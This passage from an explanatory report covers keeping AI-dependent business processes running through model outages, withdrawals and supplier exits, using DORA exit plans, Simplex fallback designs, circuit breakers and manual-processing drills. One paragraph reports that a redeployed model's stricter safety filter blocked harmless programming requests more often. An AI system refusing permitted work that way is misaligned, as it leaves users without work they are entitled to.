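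It is unclear whether the work got better or worse. In March, one contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He was defending a policy he had helped carry out. Neither he nor the contractor offered measurements.

Michael also told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. A second model that was already certified would probably have shortened the switch, because certification was one of the slowest parts. People would still have had to move the prompts and workflows they had built around Claude.

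### Exit plans for financial firms

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to be prepared to leave their IT suppliers. They must have an exit strategy for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. This would normally include a language model that a firm accesses over the internet and uses for such a function.

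The exit strategy has to cover supplier failure, declining service quality and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory obligations or harming its service to clients. It has to document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It also has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period.

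When a firm replaces an AI component, moving the data is likely to be easier than testing the new model. A plan to switch to another model is of little use until that model has passed the firm's own tests with prompts written for it. For those tests, the firm would need something like the invoice agent's recorded cases and thresholds, and it would have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed.

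The act does not bind the hypothetical company, because the company is not a financial firm, but it could still ask for a transition period in its contract. At 1,000 invoices a month, a 90-day period would let the company compare the two models on about 3,000 live invoices. The transition period helps only as long as the provider is able and allowed to keep the service running.

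## Keeping a service running when the AI fails or is withdrawn

A company can plan a permanent change of model over months, but a model can also stop working without notice for a few hours or weeks. The company therefore needs a fallback, a simpler way of working that takes over when the AI component is unavailable or people no longer trust it.

### No answers and wrong answers

Ordinary code can quickly detect when a model doesn't answer, because the harness receives an error message or no reply at all. Wrong answers are harder to detect because they produce no such signal. In August and early September 2025, users complained of inconsistent answers from Claude, and Anthropic later found three faults in its infrastructure. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst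 hour. A monitor that only counted error messages could have missed this, so a company has to rely on its checks between steps to notice such a failure.

Many outages are also partial. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to some Claude models failed over roughly two hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). At that error rate, if the hypothetical invoice agent made 20 model calls per invoice and never retried, it would finish about 12% of its invoices (0.9²⁰). With up to three attempts per call, it would finish about 98%, provided the failures were independent.

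### Two interruptions in June 2026

A larger outage had occurred two weeks earlier, on 2 June. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) records that the company began investigating at 06:04 UTC and announced 35 minutes later that it had identified the problem. The complete timeline in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026) shows a fix at 10:42 and the end of the incident at 11:49, after 5 hours and 44 minutes. The errors affected the chatbot, Claude Code, the developer console and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software uses the models.

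The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that during the Claude outage, programs received error codes 500 and 529, programmers lost their coding assistants, and systems that sorted customer requests or analysed text stopped. Mint's *Anthropic's Claude hit by major outage affecting chat, API and developer tools* calls the outage partial, so some requests probably still succeeded, but neither account gives the share that failed. Customers could still use other providers' models or do the work themselves.

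The second interruption began with a US government order, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

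Anthropic's other models kept working, and users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, just over 18 days after the cutoff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a stricter safety filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The system passed each blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. A company that had built a coding agent on Fable 5 therefore needed to test the agent again before switching back.

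### The Simplex architecture

Engineers of aircraft and robots have a well-developed method for using a component they can't fully trust. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this method, the Simplex architecture. It has a capable but unproven controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that selects which one to use.

At each decision, the capable controller proposes a command. The monitor works out every state the system could reach under that command before the next decision. If the simple controller could still recover from all of them, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. As long as the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor's predictions are correct, the system stays in recoverable states, however bad the capable controller's commands are.

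Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/(2a), or 2 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the braking controller once the wall is within 2.2 metres. If it waited until the wall was 1 metre away, the robot would crash even if the brakes worked perfectly.

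Sha also questioned the common belief that writing software in several different ways makes it robust. In his model, a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, runs for time t without failing with probability

e^(−kCt/E),

where k is a constant. If one program built with the whole budget has a 90% chance of completing a mission, three programs with a third of the budget each have a 73% chance (0.9³). A majority vote among them succeeds only 82% of the time, even if they fail independently. A fallback with a tenth of the complexity and half the budget succeeds 98% of the time. Voting does better than the single program once the latter's reliability exceeds about 96%, but that again assumes independent failures, which Knight and Leveson did not find.

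The Boeing 777 has a similar pair of controllers. Its normal flight control software is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747. Researchers have since applied the idea to machine learning. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks safety while the system runs, instead of requiring advance proof that the simple controller is safe. The paper proves that this design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

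Returning control to the capable controller is a separate problem. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version retrains the capable controller, a neural network, after it issues an unsafe command, and can then return control to it. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

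### How much carries over to office work

Crenshaw (2008) argued that Simplex could combine any two algorithms to get the features of one and the safety of the other. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), however, describes adapting Simplex to agents based on language models as an open question.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers must demonstrate for a Simplex design. The monitor must detect danger early enough, the fallback must be able to keep the system safe, and an analysis must cover anything the two controllers share, such as sensors or power. All three are difficult to demonstrate for the invoice agent. A robot can measure its distance from a wall, but a payment system's monitor would have to determine whether a payment is correct, which was the agent's job. The fallback might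 also depend on the same supplier list and login as the agent.

It is also unclear what a safe state would be. A robot on the ground can usually stop. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller only has to manage situations that might become dangerous. But a company that stops paying invoices to prevent wrong payments will soon owe late fees, and a supplier may stop deliveries.

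A company can use the same separation of roles without the mathematical guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for changes that agents propose to cloud systems, and acknowledges that the gate's judgement of whether a change makes sense is only probabilistic. Guarantees are still possible for limits that code can calculate exactly. For example, if the payment tool blocks any payment that would bring the day's unreviewed total above £20,000, the agent can't lose more than £20,000 a day through unreviewed payments, whatever the model does.

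As in Simplex, an office has to switch to its backup early enough for the backup to work. The company has to start processing invoices by hand while it can still finish them before they fall due, just as the robot has to brake while it still has room to stop before the wall.

### Circuit breakers

When a provider fails, a harness that keeps calling it wastes time and adds to the load on a service that may already be overloaded. With three attempts of 30 seconds each, every invoice would wait 90 seconds before failing. Programmers avoid this with a circuit breaker, a piece of code with three states that sits between the harness and the provider.

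While the breaker is closed, requests go through and the code counts failures. If too many fail, for example 10 of the last 20, the breaker opens. It then rejects every request immediately, and the harness uses the fallback. After a set time, perhaps a minute, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few test requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

The thresholds and responses should depend on the type of error. With the 10% failure rate of 16 June, this breaker would normally stay closed, and retries would deal with most errors. During the suspension of Fable 5, the API returned error 404, which means the requested item does not exist. Retrying could not help, so the breaker should open at the first 404 and alert a person.

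A standard breaker can't detect wrong answers, but the harness can also count outputs that its checks reject. If the checks normally reject 5% of the reader's outputs and that suddenly rises to 30%, the breaker can open even though every request gets a reply. The breaker then works somewhat like the monitor in Simplex, but only for errors the checks can recognise.

### What can take over

The fallback a customer needs depends on what has failed. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft stopped Claude's mail, calendar and search tools for Microsoft 365 from working reliably for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic (2026). Switching models would not have repaired the tools. The table compares this failure with the two interruptions in June.

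| Fallback | Outage of 2 June | Fable 5 suspension | Microsoft 365 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another host | Possibly | No | No |
| Another model from the same provider | Unreliable | Yes | No |
| Another provider's model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary code with fewer functions | Yes | Yes | Only for documents already received |
| Queue | Yes | Until the work falls due | Yes |

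Thoughtworks suggests using another host for the same model because this avoids differences in output. But the government order applied to the model itself, and Anthropic had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services too. Thoughtworks thinks keeping a different model ready is worth the extra complexity only in some cases.

Ordinary code usually offers fewer functions than the AI it replaces. If a search based on meaning fails, for example, a website can switch to keyword search and tell the user. In the hypothetical company, the small programs written for the 12 large suppliers could still read 60% of the invoices. Code could match one of these invoices to a purchase order if the supplier has exactly one open order and every amount agrees. All other invoices would have to wait or be handled by a person.

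A queue stores the waiting work, which the harness should sort by due date rather than order of arrival. Before paying a delayed invoice, the harness has to check the records again, because a colleague may have paid it by hand. A queue is useful only if the service returns in time. The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024, but by July the chatbot was offline and its supplier had furloughed most of its staff. The supplier later collapsed, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*.

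### Two providers and a shared cause

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, or about 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August. A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year.

If two such providers fail independently, both are down only 0.005² of the time, so at least one is available 99.9975% of the time. If instead a shared cause stops both for 0.1% of the time, and each also fails separately for about 0.4%, both are down about 0.001 + 0.004² of the time, so at least one is available about 99.9% of the time.

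| Arrangement | Availability | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two providers, independent failures | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, shared cause 0.1% of the time | 99.90% | 8.9 hours |
| As above, but one switch in ten fails | 99.86% | 12 hours |

Several providers have failed at the same time. On 3 September 2026, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok began failing within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the providers' incident records and found that the three incidents overlapped for 93 minutes. Some users may have regained access earlier, because a provider can keep an incident open while it monitors the recovery. A Duke University service notice, *AI* (2026), shows that the university had trouble with both Claude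 and OpenAI's services that day.

The headline summary of The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all failed for the same reason, but the companies' statements don't support this. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic mentioned infrastructure issues, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", meaning other users of its machines. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it is unclear which partners the outage affected, so the failures may still have had a partly shared cause.

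Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity also failed on the same morning in June 2024. But rivals often keep running. During another ChatGPT outage, traffic to Gemini and Claude rose slightly and both mostly remained stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*.

The 93 minutes on 3 September are about seven times the total time that the table's independent providers would both be down in a year. But 93 minutes is only 0.018% of a year, so the assumed 0.1% may be too pessimistic for failures at the providers. A customer also has to count causes on its own side, such as a broken internet connection or a fault in the software that switches between providers. A second provider is therefore worth having for short failures of the first, but the company should not rely on the 99.9975%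 figure.

### When people lose practice

If every model is unavailable, people have to do the work, and they may have become worse at it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

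Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so changes other than the introduction of AI could explain the decline. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have had less time for each patient. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Unless the AI made detection worse, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study is still a good reason to measure how well doctors perform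 without AI.

Anthropic's experiment was randomised but studied a different question, how using AI affects learning a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers use a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

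Participants took the quiz immediately afterwards, and the experiment measured how well they learned a new skill, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have. Some participants with AI also did well, especially those who asked it to explain ideas rather than just write the code. But these participants chose to work that way, so they may have been better learners to begin with.

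Evidence also suggests that AI help can leave people better prepared for an outage. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers, whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. When the assistant unexpectedly failed, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. These workers saw each suggestion and decided whether to use it, so they could learn from it in every chat. In the hypothetical company, the agent processes most invoices without anyone watching, so the staff have much less chance to learn or practise.

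### A manual procedure that exists only on paper

Suppose the company receives 50 invoices each working day and must pay each one within ten working days, counting the day it arrives. The agent refers 10% of them to a person, so the company employs enough staff to handle five invoices a day. Under its written procedure, the staff will process invoices by hand if the agent fails. The steps are correct, but the staff can process only a tenth of the volume.

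An outage like the one on 2 June would do no harm, because the invoices could wait until the agent returned. The Fable 5 suspension covered 12 working days. In that time, 600 invoices would arrive and the staff would process 60, leaving 540. No payment would be late for the first ten days, because the staff could finish the first day's 50 invoices just in time. On each of the next two days, 45 payments would become late, for a total of 90.

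The backlog would still cause problems after the agent returned. If the agent referred the usual 10% of it to staff, they would receive 54 invoices on top of the new referrals that already take up all their time.

If the programs for fixed layouts completed 25 invoices a day, half the total, 15 payments would be late by the end of day 12 instead of 90. To avoid any late payments in that time, the staff would have to process seven invoices a day instead of five, or 13 without the programs.

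The company can run a drill to find out whether its staff can do this. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and seeing whether employees can finish the task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. An hour-long drill would mostly test whether people can find the instructions. The company needs at least a full day at normal volume, and preferably two, to see how quickly a backlog grows. The results in the table are invented.

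| What to measure | Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the fallback starts | 3 hours | The alert went to someone who had left | Send alerts to a team |
| Invoices processed by hand per day | 5, not the planned 15 | Two of three people had no access to the bank | Give them access and test it monthly |
| Planted errors caught | 6 of 10 | Staff no longer compare orders line by line | Have them process some invoices by hand every week |
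| Duplicate payments attempted afterwards | 2 | Staff kept their own list of payments | Use the shared payment record |
| Time to clear the backlog | 6 days | The agent's referrals overloaded the staff | Arrange temporary help in advance |

The company should run planted errors through a test copy of the payment system and stop the drill if a real invoice is about to become late. Counting missed errors is as important as counting invoices, because tired staff can reach the planned number by approving invoices without reading them. The company should repeat the drill after it loses experienced staff, since the remaining staff may be slower or miss more errors.
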